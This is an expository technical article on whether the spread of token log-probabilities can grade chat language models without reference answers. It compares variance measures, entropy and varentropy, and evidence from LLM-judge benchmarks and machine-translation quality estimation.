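# Token-Probability Variance as a Reference-Free Measure of Answer Quality in Chat Language Models

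## Token probabilities and grading without reference answers

Token-probability variance is a proposed way of grading chat language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, using probabilities they already compute. A language model writes one token (a small piece of text) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every token it might choose next. *Language Models can Evaluate Themselves via Probability Discrepancy* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposed that when a capable model answers the same question many times, its answers should all have about the same probability under that model, while a weaker model's should vary more. If this holds, a tester could tell which of two models is better without an answer key, human voters or another model to grade the answers.

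### From tokens to the probability of a response

Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this next-token distribution with the text "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. "All" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The model picks one token, adds it to the text, and computes a new distribution for the next position.

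Because each distribution takes the earlier tokens into account, the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose someone asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and a model answers "Charles Darwin did." in four tokens (the probabilities are invented):

| Token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Charles | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| Darwin | 0.95 | −0.05 |
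| did | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| . | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| Whole response | 0.342 (product) | −1.07 (sum) |

The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability. It is 0 if the token is certain and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely. Logarithms turn the product of token probabilities into a sum. Multiplying a few hundred probabilities gives an inconveniently small number, while adding their logarithms gives something like −150.

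The sum has a defect, though. Take an answer of eight tokens that are, on average, exactly as likely as these four. Its probability is 0.342 squared, or about 0.117, and its log-probability is −2.15, although no part of it was any more surprising. Longer answers therefore look worse simply for being longer. Dividing by the number of tokens removes the effect, and both answers come out at −0.27. This quotient is the mean log-probability, and it is the usual starting point for comparing responses. (Perplexity, an older yardstick for language models, is the same quantity in another form: the exponential of its negative.)

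Dividing by length creates a smaller problem, because the mean depends on how a model tokenizes the text. If another model's vocabulary had "Charles Darwin" as a single token with probability 0.76, the same sentence would have the same total of −1.07 but only three tokens, so its mean would be −0.36. For this reason, Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing perplexities between models that split text differently, and the same applies to mean log-probabilities.

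### Sampling, temperature and post-training

A decoding method chooses each token from the model's probability distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always produces the same text and there is no variation between answers to measure. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, greedy text also tends to be generic and repetitive, and most systems instead sample the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A different token early on can change the rest of the answer, so repeated sampling gives a collection of different responses, each with its own mean log-probability.

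Temperature controls how random the draws are. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax, so a temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the highest-scoring words and a temperature above 1 spreads it more evenly. In the four-word example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 at temperature 1 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. Its log-probability rises from −0.82 to −0.53 to −0.05. At temperature 10, the four words have nearly equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27. Anyone comparing log-probabilities needs to know whether the software computed them before or after dividing by the temperature.

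How the model was trained also matters. Developers first train a network to predict the next token in enormous collections of text, mostly from the web. The resulting pretrained model is good at continuing documents but poor at following instructions. Developers then train it on instructions paired with suitable responses, and after that on pairs of responses in which someone, usually a person, has marked one as preferable. These later stages, called post-training, produce the chat model.

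Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, show the difference by asking for three examples of how central-bank bond purchases affect daily life. The pretrained LLaMA-13B produced three variations on "increasing the money supply", while Vicuna-13B, a chat model built from it, wrote about interest rates, inflation and employment. Post-training also changes what the probabilities mean. In a pretrained model, 0.44 for "all" estimates how often text like this continues that way, but in a chat model the figure also reflects which responses the trainers rewarded.

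### What it costs to grade a chat model

Stanford CRFM's *HELM Instruct* (2024) lists three familiar ways to judge how well a model follows instructions: compare its output with reference answers, let people choose between two models' outputs, or let another language model choose.

Reference answers work best when a question has one short correct answer. MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and a few lines of code can grade it. But the questions are on the web, where models get much of their training text. A model that has trained on the questions will score higher than it would on unseen ones, a problem known as data contamination.

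Open-ended questions need much more labour. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2023) first asked annotators to write the reference answers for *AlignBench*, a Chinese benchmark, from scratch, but this proved too hard. GPT-4 then wrote drafts, which the annotators corrected. For the two thirds of the queries that depend on factual knowledge, the annotators also searched the web and recorded the URL and a quotation for each piece of evidence. This produced 683 usable items.

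People can judge answers by voting, without reference answers. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Zheng and colleagues gathered around 30,000 votes there in a month. Hired voters are expensive. According to the project page of *AlpacaEval*, an automatic benchmark, 1,000 human comparisons cost $300 and take roughly ten hours. Its GPT-4 judge made the same number of comparisons in 24 minutes for $13.60, at the prices of the time.

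An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another, and the practice spread quickly. Three benchmarks of 2023 and 2024 that use such judges supply much of the evidence on probability spread:

- MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics, and GPT-4 scores the answers.
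- AlpacaEval consists of 805 single instructions, and its score is the rate at which a GPT-4 judge prefers the tested model's answer to a fixed baseline model's.
- AlignBench consists of the 683 Chinese queries just described, and GPT-4 rates each answer from 1 to 10 with the reference answer pegged at 8.

These benchmarks are old for the field, but recent papers still use or cite them. *COIG-P* (2025), which introduced a Chinese training set, used AlignBench as its main test, with the newer GPT-4o as judge. *FairJudge* (2026) begins its history of automatic judging with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena.

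Language models make errors as judges. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped their order, its verdict stayed the same only 65% of the time. Answer length is a bigger problem. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested the benchmark's baseline model, which by construction scores 50% against itself. Its win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. They then fitted a regression to estimate how much of each verdict came from the difference in length, and set that part to zero. This narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6% and raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that, even with this correction, length instructions alone still moved one model's win rate from 23% to 29%.

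Judges can also be wrong about the content. On *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, one running on GPT-4o scored 56.57% overall. Newer models judge better, but a small experiment by Zheng and colleagues shows the underlying difficulty. It used ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, and GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When GPT-4 was given a reference solution, it failed in only 3 of 20. References are hard to produce because they contain information that the judge may lack.

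Grading is reference-free when it doesn't compare an answer with a correct or model answer. Dubois and colleagues apply the term to LLM judges such as AlpacaEval's, which compare two answers without an answer key. Xia and colleagues want to remove the judge as well. They object that a purpose-built judging model stays fixed while tasks and models change, and that a model in training can learn to exploit its weaknesses. Using GPT-4 instead means paying for each call, sending possibly confidential data to an outside company and accepting that company's terms of use. Without a key or a judge, only the model's own probabilities remain as a basis for grading.

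### The precedent in machine translation

Translation researchers had faced this problem for twenty years. Someone who uses a translation system on a new sentence has no reference translation but still wants to know whether to trust the output. Predicting quality without a reference is called confidence estimation or quality estimation, and it came to translation from speech recognition in about 2003. A summer workshop team at Johns Hopkins University combined many signals in a trained classifier (Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2004, *Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*). Ueffing and Ney (2007), in *Word-Level Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*, relied more directly on probability. They took the system's list of candidate translations, added up the probabilities of all the candidates containing a given word, and marked the word as correct if the total passed a threshold.

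The closest earlier work to the 2024 proposal is *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020). They had professional translators rate the output of neural systems for six language pairs on a scale from 0 to 100, and tested which of the systems' internal numbers correlated with the ratings. The table gives the correlations for three of them: the mean log-probability of the translation, the standard deviation of the token log-probabilities within it, and the variance of the mean log-probability over 30 runs with random parts of the network switched off. The sign of both spread measures is reversed, so a positive figure means that less spread went with better translations.

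| Language pair | Mean log-probability | Spread inside the translation | Variance over 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian–English | 0.647 | 0.595 | 0.332 |
| Estonian–English | 0.486 | 0.471 | 0.356 |
| Nepali–English | 0.482 | 0.472 | 0.299 |
| Sinhala–English | 0.399 | 0.418 | 0.307 |
| English–Chinese | 0.257 | 0.301 | 0.232 |
| English–German | 0.208 | 0.264 | 0.164 |

So spread did carry information about quality. One pair of Estonian sentences shows how. Their translations had nearly identical mean log-probabilities, −0.50 and −0.48, yet the human ratings were 62 and 1. In the bad translation the probabilities jumped up and down, high for common function words and low for the words that carried the meaning, and the average hid this. But the variance over repeated runs, which most resembles the idea of sampling a model many times, was the weakest of the three measures for every language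 pair. Fomicheva and colleagues give a simple reason: variance alone ignores how high or low the probabilities are. (The resemblance is also loose. They disturbed the network and rescored a translation, whereas Xia and colleagues leave the network alone and compare different answers.)

The level of token probability is not a reliable measure of quality either. In *Are Generative Models Underconfident?*, Dinh and Niehues (2025) examined a case where a speech-translation model could continue equally well with a comma, "like" or "such as". The probability was split among the three options, so whichever one the model chose looked doubtful, even though all were acceptable. When the same model transcribed speech, a task with one right wording, most of the tokens it chose had probabilities close to 1. Chat leaves far more room for alternative wordings than translation does.

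### Two claims in one hypothesis

Xia and colleagues state their hypothesis for any single question: a model that can answer it accurately tends to have "a more uniform probability distribution" over its responses than a less proficient model. They built a grading method on it, ProbDiff, which has each model revise its own answers and compares the probabilities before and after. (Whether nearly equal probabilities really indicate a confident model is a separate matter, which needs the notions of entropy and varentropy.)

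The hypothesis makes two claims, and either can be true without the other. The first is that, of two models, the one with the smaller spread is better. The second is that a model's answer is more likely to be good where its spread is small. Suppose a strong model has a spread of 0.01 on every question, whether it answers correctly or not, and a weak model has a spread of 0.05 on every question. Spread then ranks the two models correctly but doesn't help decide which answers to trust. Now suppose that in both models the spread doubles whenever the answer is wrong, but post-training has reduced all of the weaker model's values to a fraction of the stronger one's. Spread then separates right answers from wrong ones well within each model, but ranks the weaker model above the stronger one.

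The two claims also need different evidence. Testing the claim about models requires many models whose ranking is already known from another source, while testing the claim about answers requires only one model and many graded answers. Xia and colleagues word their hypothesis in terms of a question and an accurate response, but their first plot of it compares a model with a high AlpacaEval score to one with a lower score, which bears on the ranking of models. Each translation correlation in the table above comes from the sentences of a single system, so these results lend some support to the claim about answers but none to the claim that spread can rank models.

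## Choosing which spread to measure

"Variance of token probabilities" can mean several calculations, all of which start from the log-probabilities of the tokens a model chose. One compares whole answers with each other, another compares the tokens within a single answer, and a third compares tokens at the same position in different answers. They can give conflicting results for the same set of answers, so a published variance is hard to interpret without its formula.

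### The formulas

Suppose a model answers one prompt N times. Answer i has Tᵢ tokens, and ℓᵢₜ is the log-probability of its token at position t. The mean log-probability of the answer is

mᵢ = (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ ℓᵢₜ

The spread across responses is the variance of these means, where m̄ is their average:

(1/N) Σᵢ (mᵢ − m̄)²

This spread comes closest to the hypothesis of Xia and colleagues, because it is small when a model gives all its answers about the same probability. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) use it to detect hallucinations (fluent but made-up statements). Their score adds the variance to the average entropy of the next-token distributions, which they estimate from the candidate tokens returned by the provider. GPT-5.4 returned only one candidate per token, so the entropy term was zero and the score was just the variance. AUROC is the probability that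 the score ranks a random faulty case above a random sound one, and chance is 0.5. Across seven datasets, the score's AUROC ranged from 0.560 for summaries of financial texts to 0.812 for reading handwritten cheques.

Pawar and colleagues also warn that the variance produces extreme outliers. If nine answers each have a mean log-probability of −0.3 and a tenth has −1.3, the variance is 0.09. Without the tenth answer, it would be 0.

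The within-response variance needs only one answer:

(1/Tᵢ) Σₜ (ℓᵢₜ − mᵢ)²

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evaluation of Large Language Model based on Glass-box Features*, call it Softmax-Var. It is the square of the spread that Fomicheva and colleagues measured inside translations. A high value means that the model was sure of some tokens and unsure of others. A low value doesn't mean that the model was sure, since an answer in which every token has a probability of 0.1 has a variance of zero. (Varentropy is something else again. Ahmed, Ong and DeLuca (2026), in *LogitScope*, compute it from all the tokens a model could have chosen at one position.)

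The per-position variance compares the N answers one position at a time, where ℓ̄ₜ is the average log-probability at position t:

(1/N) Σᵢ (ℓᵢₜ − ℓ̄ₜ)²

It gives a separate value for every position, so in principle it can show where in an answer the trouble lies.

The revision gap, on which ProbDiff relies, is not a variance but a difference between two mean log-probabilities:

m(revised) − m(first)

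Xia and colleagues use it as the simplest stand-in for the variance, partly because testers usually run mathematics and coding tasks with greedy decoding, where repeated sampling returns the same answer.

Two answers drawn independently from the same model are enough to estimate the variance of their log-probabilities, because the squared difference between the two values is on average twice the variance. ProbDiff, however, averages the plain difference over many questions. For independent draws, the positive and negative differences would cancel out to zero whatever the variance, so the revision gap is informative only to the extent that revising differs from sampling again. Xia and colleagues expect that it does, because the first answer should sit near a local peak of probability. Changing it should then lower the probability, and more steeply in a weaker model. The gap therefore measures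 how steeply probability falls around one answer.

### What access each measure needs

The three variances need only the log-probability of each chosen token, which some commercial providers supply. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log-probabilities for the 20 most probable tokens at each position, but only along the text the model wrote.

The revision gap, at least as Xia and colleagues define it, requires an extra run of the model. Their formula uses the probability of the revised answer given only the original question. The log-probabilities returned with the revision are conditional on a longer prompt, which also contained the model's first answer and instructions for improving it. To get the probability the formula needs, the tester has to place the revised text after the original question and run the model over it again. This is easy with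 downloadable weights but impossible through an interface that returns log-probabilities only for text the model generates.

If a provider returns no log-probabilities, a tester could ask the model how confident it is, but the reply measures something different. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) examined the internal signals behind such replies, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B, and found that these signals explained much of the stated confidence that token log-probabilities did not.

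### Probabilities or logarithms

Published formulas are sometimes ambiguous about whether to take logarithms. Huang and colleagues describe Softmax-Var as the variance of log-probabilities, but the symbols in their formula stand for plain probabilities. Xia and colleagues' formula for mean log-probability also omits the logarithm.

Measuring the variance of log-probabilities instead of probabilities can change which answers look uneven. Probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 differ by only 0.009, but their natural logarithms differ by 2.3, so the variance of log-probabilities depends heavily on the least likely tokens. It also has no upper limit, while the variance of probabilities is at most 0.25.

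Fomicheva and colleagues motivate their measure with two translations of two words each. The words have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 in one translation, and 0.5 and 0.5 in the other. Both average 0.5, although the system behaved differently in each case. The example works only for plain probabilities. Their formula uses logarithms, which average −1.20 and −0.69, so the mean alone already separates the two translations.

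Length also matters for measures that compare whole answers. Huang and colleagues tried a variance over ten sampled answers, and it followed GPT-4's grades less closely than Softmax-Var did. They suspect that ten samples were too few. But their formula, as printed, uses the probability of the entire response without taking a logarithm or dividing by length, so the shortest answers dominate the variance. Their weak result is therefore poor evidence against measuring the spread of mean log-probabilities across answers.

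A smaller ambiguity is whether to divide by N or by N − 1, which statisticians often use for samples. With three answers, dividing by N − 1 makes the variance 1.5 times as large, enough to push many values over a fixed threshold.

### One question, three answers

Suppose a model answers "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" three times, using four tokens each time. The log-probabilities are invented but consistent with each other. For example, "Charles" has the same value whenever it begins an answer.

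| Answer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Mean | Within-response variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Darwin wrote it | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.8 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.48 |
| It was Charles Darwin | −1.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.48 |
| Charles Robert Darwin did | −0.2 | −1.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.48 |
| Variance over the three answers | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |

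The three means are identical, so the spread across responses is zero and the model looks stable. Yet each answer has one token that is far less probable than the rest, giving a within-response variance of 0.48. The unlikely token falls in a different place each time, so the per-position variance is 0.57 at three of the four positions. All three answers are correct and differ only in wording.

For the revision gap, suppose the model rewrites its first answer as "Charles Darwin published it", with log-probabilities of −0.2, −0.2, −2.6 and −0.2. The new mean is −0.8 and the gap is −0.2. If the model had returned its first answer unchanged, which Xia and colleagues' prompt allows, the gap would have been zero.

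The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. If every token had a log-probability of −0.7 in one answer, −1.1 in a second and −1.9 in a third, the variance within each answer would be zero, but the variance across the three answers would be 0.25.

When the responses are equally long, the variance of all the token log-probabilities taken together equals the average within-response variance plus the spread across responses. In the Darwin example, the total variance is 0.48, and all of it comes from variation within responses.

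The spread across responses also can't exceed the average per-position variance, and it is usually much smaller because fluctuations at different positions cancel in the mean. If the fluctuations are uncorrelated, the spread across responses is 1/T of the average per-position variance, where T is the number of tokens in each answer. For 40-token answers, a per-position variance of 0.5 would then correspond to a spread of 0.0125, so a threshold tuned for one measure won't work for another.

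Something similar happens in real models. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) tracked the chat model Zephyr through its stages of training. Preference training with direct preference optimization (DPO) reduced the average entropy per token from 1.175 to 0.776, leaving about two thirds of it. On questions where all the sampled answers had the same meaning, comparing the answers could no longer reveal any uncertainty, but token entropy still had an AUROC of 0.603. That is a weak signal, and it concerns entropy rather than variance, but it shows that a model can give answers with the same meaning every time while remaining uncertain about individual tokens.

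### Kumar's experiment with per-position variance

Kumar (2025), in *Detecting Token-Level Hallucinations Using Variance Signals*, used per-position variance to compare three models on 100 questions from SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension dataset. Kumar chose questions whose accompanying passages don't contain the answer, cut each passage to 300 characters, and had each model answer three times at a temperature of 0.9. Kumar marked a token as hallucinated if the variance at its position over the three answers exceeded 0.5.

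| Model | Tokens counted | Tokens flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 4,000 | 2,897 | 72.42% |
| Falcon 1B | 4,000 | 2,590 | 64.75% |
| Mistral 7B | 2,396 | 641 | 26.75% |

The models' names give their approximate number of parameters, from 125 million to 7 billion. The order of the models stayed the same for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, and Kumar concludes that larger models hallucinate less.

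But the experiment doesn't test whether the flagged tokens were false. It defines hallucination as high variance, so the percentages only measure how often variance was high. The choice of questions makes this worse. Since the passage doesn't contain the answer, a good model should decline to answer, but it might do so in three different wordings and have many tokens flagged. No tokens would be flagged if a model invented the same name three times with great confidence. By Kumar's rule, 75% of the tokens in the correct Darwin answers would count as hallucinated.

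The per-position comparison also stops being meaningful soon after the answers diverge. While the answers are identical, each token follows the same text and has the same probability, so the variance is zero. At the first difference, the formula compares alternative tokens from one distribution, which is reasonable. After that, it compares tokens that follow different texts. In the example, position 3 compares "wrote" with "Charles" and "Darwin", and the variance of 0.57 there reflects only word order. A single extra word early in an answer shifts every later token.

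This matters because small differences can have large consequences. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for "forking tokens", where resampling leads to a very different outcome, and found many, including punctuation marks. They avoid the alignment problem by taking one response and having the model continue it many times from a given position, with the earlier text fixed. If the outcomes change markedly from one position to the next, the token in between mattered.

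The drawback is that this method requires sampling many continuations. *Forking Fast* (2026) uses 200 continuations from every token as its reference and tests a reduced version with 15 continuations from every fourth token, which needs about a fiftieth as many in total. Wider spacing harms the estimates most near the forks, where precision is needed.

Kumar's ranking of the models also has two problems. Mistral differs from the other two in size, but it also comes from another developer, has had instruction tuning, and ran at reduced numerical precision, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. In addition, three models would fall into the expected order by chance one time in six.

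Mistral's answers were also shorter, averaging 24 positions. The 4,000 tokens counted for GPT-Neo and Falcon correspond to 100 questions at the maximum of 40 positions each. Kumar notes that variance typically rises after position 10 and that answers under 15 tokens rarely show much of it, so shorter answers should lower the rate. But length can't explain the whole difference, because even if Mistral had filled all 40 positions every time and every additional token had been flagged, its rate would have been 56%, still below Falcon's.

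Kumar reports a hallucination rate of about 60% for Mistral with one answer per question, more than twice the rate with three answers. But under the paper's formula, no token can exceed the threshold when there is only one answer, because the log-probability at each position equals its own average and every variance is zero. Some other calculation must have produced the 60% figure, which casts doubt on whether the code behind the main table follows the published formula.

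The experiment therefore provides at best weak evidence that spread can rank models, and no evidence that it separates good answers from bad ones.

### Is an even path better?

There is a mathematical argument for even token probabilities within an answer, but it applies to a different kind of model. Yao (2026), in *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models*, studied LLaDA-2.1-mini, which starts with a block of blanks and can fill them in any order. It can therefore produce the same text in many different orders, with different probabilities at each step.

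Yao fixes a target text and its total probability P, and asks which path gives greedy decoding the best chance of reproducing the text. For example, a text of two tokens with a total probability of 0.36 could have token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6, or 0.9 and 0.4. Greedy decoding is certain to follow the even path, because a token with a probability above 0.5 is always the most probable one. On the uneven path, it may choose another token over the one at 0.4, since the alternative could have a probability of up to 0.6. Raising the other token's probability from 0.6 to 0.9 doesn't make up for this, because greedy decoding would have chosen that token anyway.

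In the general proof, Yao defines f(q) as the chance that greedy decoding picks the target token when its probability is q, and multiplies these chances over all n steps. Under Yao's model of the competing tokens, each further drop of the same size in log-probability lowers log f by more than the one before. Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions, then implies that the product is largest when every step has the same probability, P^(1/n). Yao measures departure from this ideal by the variance of the log-probabilities along the path, which is again the within-response variance.

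The measure was also correlated with correctness, though often only weakly. Yao graded 94,852 answers from four benchmarks and four filling orders, and in all 16 combinations the correct answers had a lower average variance than the incorrect ones. The correlations ranged from −0.06 to −0.39. The published results contain an exception to Yao's claim that, among answers with similar mean log-probability, low variance was never worse than high variance. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the answers with lower mean log-probability were right 64.7% of the time when their variance was low and 67.3% when it was high.

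The theorem doesn't carry over directly to ordinary chat models. They write from left to right, so each text has only one path, and no other path could spread its probability more evenly. Comparing two different answers changes both the text and its total probability, which the theorem holds fixed. The theorem is also about recovering a given text by greedy decoding, whether that text is true or false, while chat models usually sample. Even LLaDA's left-to-right runs differ from a chat model's, because its predictions also depend on the blanks further ahead in the block.

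Evidence from left-to-right models is mixed. In *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) studied models that write out long reasoning before answering. They computed the average entropy of each step, rescaled the values within each solution to run from 0 to 1, and took their variance. For each question, they sampled five solutions and compared the accuracy of the one with the highest variance with that of the one with the lowest.

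With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the uneven solutions were right 52% of the time and the even ones 33%. Entropy in the correct solutions tended to fluctuate at first and then settle towards zero, as if the model tried several approaches before finding one that worked. But across three models and four mathematics benchmarks, the uneven choice did better in only seven of twelve comparisons. Gwak and colleagues measured entropy by step rather than the log-probabilities of chosen tokens, so their results don't refute Softmax-Var. They do mean that the assumption that even answers are better should be tested on the task at hand.

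### Matching the measure to the question

Xia and colleagues' hypothesis calls for the spread across responses. The other measures suit different purposes:

| What you want to know | Measure | What you need | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model give its different answers similar probabilities? | Spread across responses | Several sampled answers with token log-probabilities | Uneven tokens can cancel out, and one odd answer can dominate |
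| Was the model much less sure of some tokens in this answer? | Within-response variance | One answer with token log-probabilities | An answer with uniformly low probabilities scores zero |
| Where do the answers first diverge? | Per-position variance | Several sampled answers with token log-probabilities | Values after the first difference compare unrelated tokens |
| Does revising an answer make it less probable? | Revision gap | A first and a revised answer, both scored after the original question | It depends on how the model revises and is not a variance |

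## What a flat probability curve says about determinism

Xia and colleagues also suggest an explanation for their hypothesis: stronger models give each token of an answer a higher probability, which leads to "greater determinism" and therefore to a smaller variance. If this is right, a flat probability curve (a plot in which all the sampled responses have nearly equal log-probabilities) indicates that the model gives much the same answer every time.

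The evidence about repeated answers comes from an experiment in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the first question of each of the 80 MT-Bench items three times, the second and third times after the prompt "Answer this question again." The similarity score between the first and second answers was 86.88 for GPT-3.5 and 92.25 for GPT-4, and the two answers were identical for 17 and 21 questions, respectively. Between the first and third answers, the models' scores were almost the same, at 90.28 and 90.71. The earlier answers remained in the conversation, so the experiment partly measures how readily each model copies text from its prompt. It also involved no probabilities, so it doesn't show whether models with more similar answers have flatter curves.

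### Entropy and varentropy

The surprise of an outcome is its negative log-probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and an outcome with a probability of 0.99 has a surprise of 0.01 nats, while one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.61. Entropy is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

H = −Σ p log p

Varentropy is the variance of the surprise around that average:

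V = Σ p (log p)² − H²

Both formulas work for the possible next tokens at one position and for the possible answers to a question. For whole answers, varentropy is what a tester estimates by sampling many answers and taking the variance of their log-probabilities. (The spread across responses uses mean log-probabilities instead. If every answer has T tokens, it equals V divided by T².)

Varentropy is zero in two opposite situations. If one outcome is certain, there is only one log-probability, so nothing varies. If all outcomes are equally likely, they all have the same log-probability. Between these extremes, varentropy rises and then falls. In a choice between two options, it is 0 when each has a probability of 0.5. It rises to 0.15 when the likelier option has a probability of 0.7 and to 0.43 at 0.9, peaks near 0.92, then drops to 0.21 at 0.99 and 0.05 at 0.999. Raising the top probability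 from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore makes the choice more predictable but also spreads out the log-probabilities. The explanation of Xia and colleagues works only when the top probability is above the peak, at about 0.92.

Three distributions over whole answers show how far flatness and determinism can come apart:

| Distribution | Entropy | Varentropy | Chance that two sampled answers are the same |
|---|---|---|---|
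| A: one answer at 0.99, another at 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.21 | 98.0% |
| B: 100 answers at 0.01 each | 4.61 | 0 | 1.0% |
| C: one answer at 0.5, fifty at 0.01 each | 2.65 | 3.83 | 25.5% |

B is the least deterministic of the three distributions, yet it has the flattest curve, because every answer sampled from it has a log-probability of exactly −4.61. A model with distribution A nearly always gives the same answer, but its varentropy is higher than B's because the rare second answer is much less probable than the first. Xia and colleagues found a flatter curve for the stronger of two chat models, but the flatness alone doesn't show that the stronger model was more deterministic.

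The height of the curve does distinguish A from B. Almost all of A's answers lie at −0.01, and all of B's at −4.61. The height matters even more with few samples. Ten answers drawn from A are all identical about 90% of the time, which gives a variance of zero, the same as for B. About 9% of the time, exactly one of the ten is the rare answer, and the variance is 1.9. Ten samples cannot give an estimate near the true value of 0.21.

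Entropy doesn't determine the spread either. Fourteen equally likely answers have an entropy of 2.64, practically the same as C's, but a varentropy of zero. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses varentropy to separate distributions that have the same entropy, and credits the measure to Kontoyiannis and Verdú (2014).

Varentropy is zero when all the options are equally likely, whether there are two or a hundred. It can be high only when their probabilities are unequal, as in C, where one answer is likely and many others are unlikely. Ahmed and colleagues take high varentropy together with high entropy as a sign that the model is split between several distinct options, but this reading can be misleading because an even split gives zero varentropy.

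### Why long answers have similar log-probabilities

Chat answers often run to hundreds of tokens, and length alone can flatten the curve. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025) proved that as a model generates a longer text, the text's mean log-probability per token approaches the negative of the average entropy of the next-token distributions used to generate it. Their theorem extends the asymptotic equipartition property from information theory. The simplest version of that property covers independent draws from one fixed distribution, which describes language poorly. The new version lets each token depend on all the earlier ones in any way, and requires only that the probabilities of tokens the model can produce stay above some floor, such as 10⁻¹⁰.

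The proof goes through the text one token at a time. At position t, the next-token distribution has entropy Hₜ, which is the expected surprise of the next token. The sampled token's surprise can be higher or lower than Hₜ, but the deviation is zero on average, whatever the earlier text was. Deviations at different positions are therefore uncorrelated, even though the tokens themselves depend heavily on one another, and the variance of the summed deviations is the sum of the expected varentropies. Dividing the sum by T to get a mean divides its variance by T². Since the variance of the sum has only T terms, each bounded, the variance of the mean shrinks at least as fast as 1/T.

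For independent tokens that all have the same distribution, the size of the effect is easy to calculate. If the varentropy per token is 1, the variance of the mean log-probability is

(1/T²) × T × 1 = 1/T

and its standard deviation is 1/√T. That is 0.10 for answers of 100 tokens and 0.03 for answers of 1,000. The spread, being the variance, falls from 0.01 to 0.001. A model that writes ten times as much therefore gets a tenth of the spread without being any better or more deterministic.

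A varentropy of 1 is a modest assumption. Ahmed and colleagues ran a small chat model, SmolLM2-135M-Instruct, over the 320-token preamble of the US Declaration of Independence and measured an average varentropy of 3.46. At that value, the standard deviation for 100 independent tokens would be 0.19.

Mudireddy and colleagues checked the theorem on texts of up to 512 tokens from GPT-2 and up to 10,240 from Llama 3.1 8B. The average surprise stayed within two predicted standard deviations of the average entropy. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, repeated the comparison with a chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and found that the standard deviation of the mean log-probability fell rapidly within the first ten tokens.

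The result held regardless of the text's quality, even for the very long texts, which Mudireddy and colleagues note could be ungrammatical and repetitive. Random sampling produces this kind of flatness in any model, good or bad.

### The part of the spread that length doesn't remove

The theorem ties each response to its own average entropy, and two responses to the same prompt can have different averages. Let hᵢ be the average token entropy along response i, and let eᵢ be the noise from the random draws. The mean log-probability is then

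mᵢ = −hᵢ + eᵢ

and the spread across responses is

Var(m) = Var(h) + Var(e) − 2 Cov(h, e)

Var(e) is the token noise, and both it and the covariance shrink toward zero as the responses get longer. The covariance can be nonzero in short responses because an unlikely token lowers the mean log-probability and may also lead to text in which later tokens are harder to predict. Var(h) comes from differences between the responses themselves and need not shrink. Mudireddy and colleagues point out that their theorem guarantees only that its two averages end up close together, not that either settles at a fixed value.

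Suppose a model answers a programming question with code half the time, at an average entropy of 0.3, and with a prose explanation the other half, at 0.5. Var(h) is then 0.01. If the varentropy is 1 per token and we ignore the covariance, the noise adds another 0.01 at 100 tokens but only 0.001 at 1,000. For longer answers, the total variance stays close to 0.01.

A second model always answers in prose, with an average entropy of 0.5 every time. At 1,000 tokens its spread is 0.001, about a tenth of the first model's. Yet its tokens are less predictable than the first model's, which have an average entropy of 0.4. The second model has the flatter curve because it always takes the same approach, and that approach could be wrong.

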